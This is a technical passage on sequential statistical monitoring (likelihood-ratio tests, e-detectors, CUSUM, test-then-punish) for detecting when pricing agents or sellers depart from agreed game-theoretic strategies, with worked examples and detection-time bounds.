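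The strategy test also detects changes that the payoff test misses. If the sellers move together from the mixed equilibrium to the one in which Seller 1 prices high and Seller 2 prices low, neither could earn more by changing only its own price, so the payoff test raises no alarm. The strategy test raises one because neither seller is following its agreed mix.

Testing each agent separately can miss a breach of a correlated agreement. When the intermediary picks high–high, high–low and low–high with equal probability, each seller prices high two thirds of the time. If the sellers ignore the intermediary and each price high independently with probability 2/3, those frequencies don't change, so neither seller's process tends to grow. The operator has to apply the ratio to the pair of prices, because independent sellers both price low on one day in nine, which never happens under the agreement.

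### How long detection takes

The speed of the test depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the two strategies:

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(a) log(q(a)/π(a)).

This is the average growth of log-wealth per round when the agent really plays q. It is zero if the strategies are identical and positive otherwise. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds until the wealth reaches a threshold b is at most

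(log b + C) / KL(q‖π),

where C is the largest absolute value of log(q(a)/π(a)) among the actions that q uses. As in the bound for the payoff test, the formula divides the required log-growth, including an overshoot of at most C, by the average growth per round.

For the seller who agreed to 50/50 and plays 70/30, the divergence is 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6, or about 0.082. A monitor of this one seller at α = 5% has a threshold of 20. The log-wealth at the alarm is at least log 20, so the expected wait is at least log 20 / 0.082, or about 36 rounds. Adding the largest log-ratio, |log 0.6| or about 0.51, to log 20 before dividing gives an upper bound of about 43 rounds.

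For small departures, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the departure, so the wait grows with the inverse square. A seller who prices high on 55% of days instead of 50% has a divergence of about 0.005, which means a wait of about 600 days. Gauthier and colleagues found the same inverse-square pattern in simulated soccer and predator–prey games.

### When the alternative is unknown

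A wrong guess about the alternative can make the test useless. Suppose the operator tests for 70/30 but the seller plays 60/40. The average log-growth is 0.6 × log 1.4 + 0.4 × log 0.6, or about −0.002, so the wealth tends to shrink even though the seller has broken the agreement. In general, the growth rate is the divergence of the true strategy from the agreed one, minus its divergence from the operator's guess. The wealth therefore tends to grow only if the guess is closer than the agreed strategy to the true one.

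One solution is to split the starting dollar among several alternatives, as the payoff test does among values of λ. If the true strategy receives a share w of the dollar, the bound on the detection time rises by log(1/w)/KL. Spreading the dollar evenly over ten alternatives, one of which is 70/30, adds about 28 rounds to the bound of 43.

The operator must multiply the ratios for each alternative before averaging across alternatives. Gauthier and colleagues do this for games with changing conditions, but their version for repeated games averages the ratios within each round and then multiplies the averages, which is equivalent to testing against a single average strategy. If the operator gives equal weight to 70/30 and 30/70, the average is the agreed 50/50, so every factor is 1 and the wealth never changes. The false-alarm limit still holds, but the test cannot detect anything. Multiplying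 first avoids this problem and adds only about 8 rounds to the bound for either alternative.

The operator can also estimate the alternative from the agent's own record. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, use such a *plug-in* test. If an agent has K possible actions and has played action a N(a) times in the first t rounds, the estimated probability of a in the next round is

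(N(a) + 1) / (t + K).

The added 1 and K keep every estimate above zero. The estimate uses only past rounds, so the operator fixes the bet before seeing the next action, and each factor still has expected value 1 when the agent complies.

With two prices, the first estimate is 1/2, so the first factor against a 50/50 agreement is 1 for either price. After one high price, the estimated probability of another is 2/3, and the next factor is 1.33 for a high price or 0.67 for a low one. After two high prices, the estimate is 3/4, and the bets keep getting larger as the record becomes more one-sided.

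After h high prices and l low ones in t rounds, the plug-in wealth against a 50/50 agreement is 2ᵗ × h! × l!/(t + 1)!. Splitting the starting dollar evenly over every possible mix of high and low gives the same wealth. If the seller prices high on 42 of the first 60 days, the wealth is about 20.4, which is just enough for an alarm. Not knowing the alternative therefore raises the typical wait from about 36 days to about 60. For the seller who had agreed to price high with probability 2/3 and switched to "always high", the plug-in alarm comes on day 17 instead of day 10.

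### Actions with an agreed probability of zero

If an agent takes an action that the agreed strategy never uses, the ratio's denominator is zero and the wealth becomes infinite, so the operator can raise the alarm at once. A compliant agent never takes such an action, so this alarm is never false. Gauthier and colleagues exclude these cases from their detection bound because the divergence is infinite and detection doesn't require evidence to accumulate over time.

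When an agreement is deterministic, such as "always price high", every departure is of this kind. The operator doesn't need to estimate frequencies and can just watch for the first low price. This works well for sellers who keep prices high under threat of a price war. The payoff test flagged such sellers on day 46 for cooperating, but a strategy test raises no alarm until one of them breaks the agreement.

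But under a deterministic agreement, one wrongly recorded price would set off the alarm. The operator can allow for slips by defining compliance as "high with probability 99%, low with probability 1%". If the alternative is 90% high and 10% low, each low price multiplies the wealth by 10 and each high price multiplies it by about 0.91. A single slip cannot take the wealth from 1 to 20, but two slips in the first 18 days can. If honest slips occur more than 1% of the time, the probability of a false alarm can exceed α.

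### Games with changing conditions

In a *stochastic game*, each round takes place in one of several states, and the players' actions affect their payoffs and the next state. A state could be the level of demand, a seller's remaining stock or yesterday's prices. The agreed strategy gives a separate distribution over actions for each state, for example "set a high price with probability 90% when demand is strong and 50% when it is weak".

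The operator observes the state and computes the ratio from the action probabilities for that state. In each state, the expected ratio is 1 if the agents comply, so the wealth is still a test martingale. The operator does not need to know how likely each state is or how actions change it, because the ratio does not depend on those probabilities. The ratio does not depend on payoffs either, so they may change over time.

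The payoff test does not work in these games because it ignores how an action affects later rounds. A price cut might raise today's profit but leave the seller out of stock for a week. Gauthier and colleagues consider a full equilibrium check intractable here, so they test whether agents follow a specified strategy, which may be an equilibrium computed beforehand. An alarm then shows that an agent has departed from the specified strategy, but not that its new strategy is more profitable.

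For the detection time, they replace the KL divergence with its average over states, weighted by how often the game visits each state under the alternative. Their proof treats the next state as independent of the past, so the bound can fail if states persist. Suppose demand is strong half the time and weak half the time, and switches once every 1,000 rounds on average. A seller who agreed to play 50/50 plays 70/30 in strong demand and complies in weak demand. The average divergence is about 0.041, which gives a bound of about 85 rounds for a threshold of 20. But monitoring has a 50% chance of starting in weak demand, when the seller's play provides no evidence of a departure for 1,000 rounds on average, so the expected wait is more than 500 rounds. The false-alarm limit still holds because it does not depend on this step.

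### Agents that punish after an alarm

Agents may behave differently if they know about the test. Capitaine and colleagues study players who run the test on each other and use the threat of punishment to maintain an agreement. The researchers compare this with financial auditing and with anti-doping programmes, where authorities track an athlete's biological measurements over time and impose sanctions when the evidence is strong enough that natural variation doesn't explain them.

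The players agree on a mixed strategy for each player. In every round, they see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. They run the plug-in test on every player, and when the test process for any player reaches N/α, where N is the number of players, everyone switches permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They all see the same record, so they switch at the same time. This adapts the *grim trigger* strategy, in which a single observed deviation ends cooperation forever.

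Capitaine and colleagues require two properties of the test:

- If everyone complies, the probability that the test ever flags a given player is at most α/N. The probability of any false punishment is then at most α.
- If some player's strategy differs from the agreed one by more than ε, the expected time to an alarm is finite, with a limit that holds for all such deviations. The difference is the total variation distance, which for two actions is the change in the probability of either one.

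Smaller departures may go undetected, but they increase a player's payoff by at most ε.

Let v be a player's payoff under the agreement, p its payoff under punishment and M its highest possible payoff. Let τ be the longest expected detection time among the deviations that the test must catch. As before, δ measures the players' patience. The threat works if

δ^τ ≥ (M − (1 − α)v) / (M − p)

for every player. Each player's average discounted payoff then lies between (1 − α)v and v, and nobody can gain more than ε + α by deviating in a way that the detection guarantee covers. If players could see each other's probabilities directly, the condition would be δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − p). Slower detection requires more patience, because a deviating player enjoys the gains for longer before the punishment starts.

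For example, two sellers might agree to price high with probability 90% each day and hold a sale otherwise. Each earns 0.567 a day on average, compared with 0.467 in the mixed equilibrium that serves as punishment. If the sellers could see each other's probabilities, δ would need to be at least 0.57. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, the slowest deviation to detect is holding sales on just over 20% of days, which takes the plug-in test about 140 days. The condition becomes δ^140 ≥ 0.69, so δ must be at least about 0.997.

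The condition is stricter than necessary for that deviation. It assumes that an undetected seller earns the maximum of 0.7 every day, but doubling the frequency of sales raises the seller's profit by only 0.007 a day. A seller who cuts prices every day gains 0.063 a day, and the test detects it on day 3.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that the expected detection time is at most

10 log(1/α)/ε² + C(1 + |log w|)/ε⁵,

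where w is the smallest probability that the agreement assigns to any action and C is a constant that they do not calculate. For the seller who agreed to 50/50 and plays 70/30, ε is 0.2 and the first term alone is about 750 rounds, compared with about 60 from the wealth formula. Halving ε multiplies the last term by 32. The bound establishes that detection takes a finite time on average, but it is too loose to predict how long.

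### Testing in batches

The detection guarantee covers only stationary deviations, in which a player switches to another fixed mix of actions and keeps to it. Capitaine and colleagues explain that no test can reliably detect every changing strategy. Because the test keeps a running total of evidence, a long record of compliance can also slow its response to a later departure. An agreement that is an equilibrium at the start may therefore stop being one after some histories. The false-alarm limit is unaffected, since it concerns only players who comply.

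Their alternative divides the game into batches of L rounds and starts afresh in each one. At the end of each batch, the players compare each player's observed action frequencies with the agreed probabilities. If the absolute differences total at least a set limit d, they switch to permanent punishment.

This works against any pattern of deviation because, while the opponents keep to their agreed mixes, a player's expected payoff depends almost entirely on how often it uses each action. A player whose frequencies stay close to the agreed ones can therefore gain little. Capitaine and colleagues prove that an undetected player gains at most d + 3(1 − δᴸ) per round. The second term accounts for the order of actions within a batch, which matters slightly because players value early payoffs more. The agreement is then an approximate *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, meaning that players have almost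 no reason to deviate at any point in play, except after some unlikely histories.

If the agreed strategies are random, however, false punishment becomes certain in the long run. Suppose a compliant seller prices high with probability 1/2 each day and is tested in batches of 100 days. With the limit d set to 0.3, the seller passes if it prices high on 36 to 64 of those days. The chance of a false alarm is about 0.35% per batch, so the chance of at least one is about 50% after 200 batches and 97% after 1,000.

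Longer batches postpone this, but they also delay punishment. For two players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, Capitaine and colleagues use batches of about 1.1 million rounds in their proof. The chance of a false alarm in any one batch is then below three in a billion, but if sellers set prices daily, a cheating seller would not face punishment until the end of a batch lasting about 3,000 years.

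| | Anytime test | Batch test |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of ever punishing compliant players** | at most α | 100% eventually, if strategies are random |
| **Deviations covered** | stationary only | all |
| **Type of equilibrium** | approximate Nash | approximate subgame-perfect, after likely histories |
| **When an alarm can occur** | any round | end of a batch |

Capitaine and colleagues recommend the anytime test where fairness matters or players dislike risk. An operator who expects agents to adapt to the monitor has more reason to test in batches, but must then accept an occasional false alarm.

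### Earlier work on policing agreements with noisy data

Economists studied such agreements long before e-values were introduced. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members choose how much to produce but cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. A low price could result from cheating or weak demand.

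The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all start a price war, returning to competitive production for a fixed number of periods before resuming the cartel. A firm that produces more than its share immediately earns more, but it also makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects exactly balance, so no firm cheats, but price wars still occur whenever demand is low enough. For example, if weak demand triggers a price war in 5% of cartel periods and each war lasts ten periods, compliant firms spend a third of their time in price wars.

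The firms in the model know that nobody has cheated, but they still carry out the punishment because the threat of it prevents cheating. In test-then-punish, too, every alarm is false if the threat deters everyone. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars can be a sign of a working cartel, although many economists had read them as failed attempts to form one.

Related work studied a principal, such as an employer, who sees results that depend on both an agent's effort and luck. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) showed that approximate equilibria can support cooperation if the relationship is long enough, even when it has a known end. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) extended the analysis to relationships without an end, where both sides prefer efficient behaviour to a one-period equilibrium.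 They can sustain efficient behaviour exactly if they care about long-run averages, and approximately if they discount the future but are patient enough.

This literature includes *review strategies*, in which the principal adds up the agent's results over a block of rounds and punishes the agent if the total is too low. Longer reviews make it easier to distinguish low effort from bad luck, because the shortfall from low effort grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. The batch test relies on the same effect.

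Cho (1995) showed in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games* that, when players do not discount the future, a simple rule that compares a weighted sum of past outcomes with a single threshold supports nearly every payoff that more complicated strategies could. The likelihood-ratio test with a fixed alternative is such a rule, because its log-wealth is a weighted count of the agent's actions.

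Long reviews may benefit patient players less than the reviews' statistical advantage suggests. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares review strategies and other schemes in which only a principal or mediator sees the performance data with schemes in which everyone sees the data and responds to it. Under a condition that makes different players' deviations distinguishable, the inefficiency of both kinds of scheme shrinks at the same power of 1 − δ as players become more patient, where δ is the discount factor.

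Capitaine and colleagues add an explicit limit on the probability of ever punishing compliant players. Test-then-punish needs this limit because a single false alarm ends cooperation permanently. Green and Porter's firms can manage without one because their price wars end and the cartel resumes.

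## Detecting drift that starts after a long period of compliance

The payoff test and the likelihood-ratio test both open a single bet in the first round and keep it running. Gauthier and colleagues assume that any departure is "active from the onset of monitoring". But sellers may comply for years before any departure, and by then the bet may have lost almost all its money.

In the earlier example of a seller who agreed to play 50/50 and an operator who bets on 70/30, a high price multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a low price by 0.6. While the seller complies, log-wealth changes by an average of

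0.5 × log 1.4 + 0.5 × log 0.6 ≈ −0.087

per round. After 1,000 compliant rounds it is near −87, so about 10⁻³⁸ of the starting dollar is left. If the seller then switches to 70/30, log-wealth rises by about 0.082 per round and has to climb from −87 to log 20, which is about 3. This takes about 1,100 rounds, compared with 36 for a seller who plays 70/30 from the start.

Tests that bet less during compliance are slowed less by it. The plug-in test of Capitaine and colleagues estimates the alternative from the seller's record, so by round 1,000 it bets almost nothing and loses little. But the old observations also keep its estimate near 50% after the switch, so it needs about 325 rounds to detect the change, compared with 60 from a fresh start. After 10,000 compliant rounds, it needs about 1,000. The payoff test also slows down. If Seller 2 leaves the mixed equilibrium for "always high" after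 1,000 rounds, the test at λ = 1 takes about 183 rounds to raise an alarm instead of 69.

### A new bet in every round

The remedy is to open a new one-dollar bet in every round and keep the old ones running. One bet then starts in the round when the seller stops complying, so it has its full dollar no matter how long the seller complied before.

Let Lₙ be the factor for round n, which is 1.4 or 0.6 in the example. After round n, a bet opened in round j is worth Lⱼ × … × Lₙ. The operator can track either the sum of all the bets or the largest one. The sum is the *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic, from the 1960s, and the maximum is *CUSUM*, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Both start at 0, and the operator can update them without storing the separate bets:

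- Sum: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)
- Maximum: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Over two high prices followed by a low one, the sum goes from 1.4 to 3.36 to 2.62, and the maximum goes from 1.4 to 1.96 to 1.18. The maximum never falls below 0.6 in this example, because a new $1 bet replaces the best old bet whenever the old one is worth less than $1.

Neither statistic is an e-process, since the gambler keeps adding money. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, gave the property that replaces it. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative running statistic M that satisfies

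E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ when no change occurs. The sum satisfies this because the gambler has put in τ dollars by round τ, and each dollar is expected to return at most a dollar. The maximum is never larger than the sum, so it is an e-detector too.

A threshold A then gives an average run length of at least A. Let N be the round of the first alarm. If there is some chance that no alarm ever comes, the average run length is infinite. Otherwise M is at least A when the alarm comes, and therefore

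A ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N].

The bets in the example are exactly fair, so the sum satisfies E[M_N] = E[N]. One round can carry the sum at most about 40% past the threshold. With A = 10,000, the average run length is therefore between 10,000 and about 14,000 rounds.

The delay after a switch to 70/30 is about log 10,000 / 0.082, or 112 rounds, whether the seller complied for ten rounds or ten thousand. This estimate is based only on the bet opened at the change and ignores its overshoot, the amount by which it passes 10,000. With the overshoot included, that bet takes at most 116 rounds on average to reach 10,000, and the other bets can only make the alarm earlier. This limit holds after any record that did not trigger an alarm, so a long record of compliance no longer helps a seller avoid detection.

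The sum raises the alarm no later than the maximum at the same threshold, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator cannot calculate a tighter threshold for the maximum. When the distributions before and after the change are both known, the operator can lower the CUSUM threshold until the average run length equals the target, which gives CUSUM the shortest possible worst-case average delay.

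If the new strategy is unknown, the operator can average the e-detectors for several alternatives, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Averaging over ten alternatives delays detection by about 28 rounds, the same as it does for a single bet. The payoff test works the same way, with 1 − λX as the factor for each round.

### Limiting false alarms over a lifetime

With daily prices, an average run length of 10,000 rounds is more than 27 years, but a false alarm may still be certain eventually. A marketplace that uses one such detector for each of 1,000 compliant pairs of sellers could expect a false alarm every 10 to 14 days. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm were instead limited to 5% per pair, the marketplace could expect at most 50 in total.

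To get a lifetime limit, the gambler must pay for all the bets from a single dollar. The operator sets aside a share w_s of it for the bet that opens in round s, and the shares sum to at most 1. The gambler's total wealth, including money not yet bet, is then a test supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies. The operator raises the alarm when the weighted sum of the bets reaches 1/α.

Shares that add up to at most 1 must become small for late starting times. A bet opened in round s has to grow by a factor of 1/(α × w_s), which takes about

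(log(1/α) + log(1/w_s)) / 0.082

rounds in the example. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use weights proportional to 1/(s log²(es)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For the shares to add up to 1, the constant of proportionality must be about 0.59. For a change after 1,000 rounds, log(1/w_s) is then about 11.6, and the delay at α = 5% is about 177 rounds. Like the estimate of 112, this ignores the other bets and an overshoot worth at most four rounds.

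| Compliant rounds before the switch to 70/30 | One bet from round 1, lifetime limit 5% | New bets, average run length 10,000 | Weighted new bets, lifetime limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 112 | 43 |
| 100 | 142 | 112 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 112 | 177 |
| 10,000 | 10,600 | 112 | 211 |
| 100,000 | 106,000 | 112 | 244 |

The detection delay grows in proportion to the compliant period if the monitor uses a single bet, but only with the logarithm of that period if it uses weighted bets, rising by about 33 rounds for each tenfold increase in the period. The delay still has no upper limit, so a lifetime guarantee cannot come with a fixed maximum delay for all change times. The delay also depends on the weights. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) divides the error in proportion to 1/s², which would give a delay of about 210 rounds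 after 1,000 compliant ones.

An operator with a known end date can avoid this growth by dividing the dollar equally among the rounds of the contract. For a contract of 2,000 rounds, the delay is then about 129 rounds no matter when the change occurs. Through round 2,000, this monitor is the same as the unweighted sum with a threshold of 20 × 2,000 = 40,000. The two kinds of guarantee therefore differ only after round 2,000, when the gambler who divided the dollar stops opening bets and the other continues.

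### Protection against early false alarms

A long average run length does not by itself prevent early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that tosses a fair coin and raises the alarm in round 1 if it lands heads and in round 7 if it lands tails. Its average run length is 4, but half of its false alarms come in the first round.

E-detectors rule this out. Ramdas proves that if no change occurs, the first alarm N at threshold A satisfies

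P(N ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/A

for every stopping time σ. The proof applies the e-detector property at whichever comes first, the alarm or σ. With A = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 rounds is at most 10%. This *optional-horizon inequality* also applies when the end of monitoring depends on events. If the operator watches a seller until it first runs out of stock, and this takes 500 rounds on average, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

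Conversely, every alarm rule that satisfies the inequality is the threshold rule of some e-detector, so an operator who wants this protection loses nothing by considering only e-detectors. Rules that control only the average run length form a larger class, and some of them react faster at the start. Ramdas compares two monitors for a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data, both with an average run length of 100. One has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation and detects an immediate shift on that observation 39% of the time. No e-detector with the same threshold can exceed 9%. But the fast-starting monitor has to be stricter afterwards, so its worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for the other.

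### Which changes a monitor can detect

The agreed strategy in the example is a single distribution, but an operator may accept many patterns of play and worry about many others. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, determined when detection is possible for independent rounds with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. The monitor must have an average run length of at least A and a false-alarm probability of at most n/A within any n rounds. Its worst-case average delay must grow at most in proportion to log A for each possible new distribution.

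Such monitors exist exactly when the operator can list countably many events, each about a fixed number of rounds, so that every distribution that could follow the change makes at least one of them more likely than any accepted distribution does. This condition is easy to meet when there is one agreed strategy. The list needs only one event for each action, because a seller who changes strategy must use some action more often than agreed.

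When the operator accepts several patterns of play, events defined on single rounds may not be enough to detect a departure. Suppose the operator accepts any Nash equilibrium of the price game, as long as the sellers play the same one every day. Instead, the sellers toss a public coin each morning to decide which one prices high and which prices low. This is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. No bet on a single round can detect it, because a bet that makes no profit on average in either of the two one-sided equilibria also makes none when a coin chooses between them.

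A test can detect the coin by using pairs of rounds. With the coin, the sellers swap roles from one day to the next half the time. In a one-sided equilibrium they never do, and in the mixed equilibrium they do with probability 2 × (2/9)², or about 10%. Ramdas proves that when each round has finitely many possible outcomes, events about two rounds are enough to catch every detectable change. The result assumes a fixed distribution. If the operator also allowed the sellers to move between equilibria from day to day, swapping roles would count as compliance and no test could detect the coin.

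In a finite game, a single e-detector can also achieve the shortest possible delay against every detectable departure, to leading order as A grows. That delay is log A divided by the growth rate of the best bet. When there is one agreed strategy, this rate is the KL divergence. The theory requires the limit on early false alarms. Ramdas constructs a model in which no bet can grow against a certain change, yet a rule that controls only the average run length detects it within two rounds on average.

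### When the earlier pattern is unknown

Sellers may have settled into a pattern that nobody wrote down. The operator then wants to detect any change in play without specifying what came before or what might follow.

Shekhar and Ramdas use *confidence sequences*, which are running intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the true value in every round. The operator starts a new confidence sequence each round for the seller's probability of pricing high, and raises the alarm when no single value lies in all the intervals. If the seller moves from 50% to 70%, the early intervals narrow around 50% and the later ones around 70% until they no longer overlap. The average run length is at least 1/α. The method generalises one that Gary Lorden published in 1971, which starts a new level-α test every round and raises the alarm at the first rejection.

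The earlier period must be long enough to reveal the old pattern. For a shift of 20 percentage points and an average run length of 10,000, Shekhar and Ramdas's delay bound for bounded data assumes about 26,500 rounds before the change. The proof requires this many, but detection can work with far fewer.

Saha and Ramdas instead compute the sum of restarted bets against every possible constant strategy and track the smallest sum. When it reaches A, no constant strategy plausibly explains the data. If the change comes late enough, the detection delay is, to leading order, log A divided by the KL divergence of the new strategy from the old one. Not knowing the old strategy in advance therefore adds little delay. In the exact version, however, the operator must update every open bet in every round, so the total computation grows at least quadratically with the number of rounds.

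Lifetime control has another drawback when any constant strategy counts as compliant. A seller who always plays 70/30 must have at least a 95% chance of never triggering an alarm. A seller who switches from 50/50 to 70/30 after 1,000 rounds could, with some tiny probability, have produced a first 1,000 rounds typical of 70/30. In that case the monitor may never raise an alarm, so the average delay is infinite. Saha and Ramdas therefore prove delay bounds that hold with high probability. For late changes, the leading term is (log(1/α) + log(1/w_s)) divided by the KL divergence.

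An alarm from either method means only that play has changed. The sellers might have moved from one equilibrium to another, or stopped colluding.

### Gradual drift

The delay calculations assume a sudden switch to a fixed new strategy. Suppose the seller's probability of pricing high rises steadily from 50% to 70% over 1,000 rounds. The bet on 70/30 loses money on average until the probability passes about 60%, around round 515. At a threshold of 10,000, the alarm comes near round 845, when the seller already prices high 67% of the time. A bet on 60/40 starts to grow sooner and raises the alarm near round 730. Averaging the two detectors raises the alarm fewer than 20 rounds later than the 60/40 bet alone, so it makes sense to include small departures among the alternatives. These figures again follow the average growth of the best bet.

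A seller could also alternate between 50 rounds at 70/30 and 50 rounds of compliance. The 70/30 bet gains about 4.1 in log-wealth over each 50 rounds of drift and loses about 4.4 over each 50 of compliance, so it rarely comes close to the threshold of log 10,000, or 9.2. The 60/40 bet gains an average of about 0.02 per round over the cycle and reaches the threshold in about 460 rounds.

Some drift may be harmless. If the operator accepts any probability of pricing high up to 55%, the bet can use 55/45 as the null strategy and multiply the wealth by 0.7/0.55 after a high price and 0.3/0.45 after a low one. The expected factor is at most 1 whenever the true probability is 55% or less. The probability can therefore drift within that limit, even in response to past prices, without weakening the false-alarm guarantee. However, detecting a switch to 70/30 then takes about 195 rounds instead of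 112.

Shin and colleagues used such a tolerance to monitor the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average score difference of −1 or less as the old state and looked for an improvement to more than +1. Their only assumption about the distribution of scores was that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

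### After an alarm

After an alarm, the operator investigates and usually wants to resume monitoring. The new monitor must start from zero and use only new data, because the data that caused the first alarm would bias it toward a second alarm.

An operator who controls the average run length can restart at the same threshold as often as necessary. Applying the optional-horizon inequality to each restart in turn limits the expected number of false alarms in t compliant rounds to t/A. Ramdas also lets this limit grow with the number of observations instead of calendar time, so it doesn't grow while the operator stops collecting data during an investigation.

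With a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5%, the budget for a restarted monitor depends on what the investigation finds. If the seller had complied, the operator can restart with the full 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm is still at most 5%, because the first monitor's budget already covers it. In the proof about detectable changes, Ramdas shows that the chance of k false alarms in a row is at most αᵏ, so the chance of two in a row is at most 0.25%.

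When the seller returns to compliance after a genuine departure, a new period begins in which a first false alarm can occur. Over ten such periods at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%. To keep the total at 5%, the operator can give the k-th period a fraction 6/(π²k²) of that 5%, since these fractions add up to 1. In the tenth period, this adds about 62 rounds to the delay in detecting a switch from 50/50 to 70/30.

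Restarting the test without an alarm also raises the risk of a false alarm. An operator who replaces a depleted bet with a new 5% test every year will detect late changes sooner, but after 14 years the chance of at least one false alarm can exceed 50%. A weighted combination of bets that start at different times also supplies new bets, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within 5%.

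## When compliant agents keep learning

The monitors for late drift treat compliance as a settled pattern of play and any lasting change as a departure. But many pricing algorithms learn from experience, so their play changes even when nothing is wrong. Only some of the monitors' guarantees still hold in that case.

### What the proofs need

The payoff test's false-alarm limit requires only the round-by-round null, not the independent, identically distributed rounds that Gauthier and colleagues assume. *E-values* (2019) illustrates the general rule with laboratories that report e-values one after another. Each laboratory only has to ensure that its e-value is valid given the earlier results, and independent e-values are a special case.

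The bound on detection time relies more heavily on stationarity, because its proof assumes that log-growth has the same average in every round. The bound also holds if the same alternative action would gain at least η in every round given the past, because the expected log-growth is then at least η²/12 per round.

If the gain does not last, the monitor may never raise an alarm. Suppose both sellers in the price game price high for 45 days, after which Seller 1 switches to the low price for good. On each of the 45 days, each seller could have earned 0.1 more by pricing low. At λ = 1, their processes for "low" therefore reach 1.1⁴⁵, or about 73, just short of the threshold of 80. Seller 1's process then stays at 73 and Seller 2's falls.

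Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022), in *Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences*, studied detection when behaviour changes but eventually settles. Their null hypothesis fixes the mean of each observation given the past, and their alternative is that this mean converges to some other value. For small α, the expected time to an alarm is close to the shortest possible for independent data. But the false-alarm probability approaches α only as the operator waits longer before the first check, and the variance of the observations must also settle. The theory does not cover two learners whose prices cycle forever.

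### A learner that triggers the payoff test

The round-by-round null requires agents to play well from the first day, but a learner misses some profit while it finds out which price earns the most.

Suppose Seller 2 always prices high. Seller 1 starts by choosing either price with probability 1/2, and after each day on which a low price would have earned more, it raises its odds of pricing low by 1%. The sellers are moving toward the equilibrium in which Seller 1 prices low and Seller 2 prices high. Seller 1 prices high on about 70 days before it almost stops doing so, and it misses about 7 in profit as a result.

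On each of those days, the increment for "low" is −0.1. At λ = 1, the wealth grows by 10% each time and passes 80 after 46 high prices, which takes about 133 days. By then Seller 1 prices low almost 80% of the time. The alarm correctly rejects the round-by-round null, but an operator who counts learning as compliance would call it a false alarm.

A no-regret algorithm guarantees only that Seller 1's average missed profit per day shrinks to zero. The weaker form of this guarantee uses *external regret*, the kind linked to coarse correlated equilibrium, which compares an agent's play with always taking one fixed action. The stronger form uses *internal regret*, which compares the agent's play with replacing one action by another wherever it occurred, such as posting a low price on every day when the agent chose clearance. If every agent's average internal regret vanishes, the record of joint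 play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria, as Gauthier and colleagues note. Both results describe the record as a whole, so neither rules out a profitable deviation on any given day.

### Compliance in every round or on average

Let mₜ be the expected payoff increment in round t given the past, for one player and one alternative action. The two versions of the null hypothesis are:

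- **Round-by-round null:** mₜ ≥ 0 in every round t.
- **Average null:** m₁ + … + mₜ ≥ 0 after every round t.

Any play that satisfies the round-by-round null also satisfies the average null. Under the average null, a player can build up a surplus over the alternative action and later use it up, but cannot start with a deficit and make it up afterwards.

Choe and Ramdas (2023) drew the same distinction in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, calling the hypotheses "strong" and "weak". In their example, one forecaster scores 0.1 better than a rival every Sunday and 1 point worse on every other day. The weak null, that the first forecaster is no better on average, is true, but the strong null, that the first forecaster is never expected to do better, is false because of the Sundays. A powerful test will therefore reject the strong null, which could mislead a reader into preferring the forecaster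 who is worse six days a week.

Choe and Ramdas built a test of the weak null that requires bounded scores but makes no assumption about how forecasts or outcomes change over time. They applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games played between 2010 and 2019 and found, at 95% confidence, that betting odds had outperformed the website FiveThirtyEight on average over most of that period.

If the sellers in a marketplace agreed to be in equilibrium every day, the operator should test the round-by-round null. The operator should test the average null if it only wants to know whether some fixed price would have served a seller better overall.

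### Which bets remain valid

A gambler who stakes the same fraction λ in every round can test the average null with the payoff test as it stands. To see why, write the wealth as

Wₜ = Mₜ × (1 − λm₁) × … × (1 − λmₜ),

where Mₜ is the product of the ratios (1 − λXₛ)/(1 − λmₛ) up to round t. Each ratio has expected value 1 given the past, so M is a test martingale. (Keeping λ below 1 ensures that no denominator is zero.) Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ,

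Wₜ ≤ Mₜ × exp(−λ(m₁ + … + mₜ)).

Under the average null, the sum in the exponent is never negative, so the wealth never exceeds M. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the same bound holds for the wealth. The operator cannot calculate M because the expected increments are unknown, but the proof only requires that M exists.

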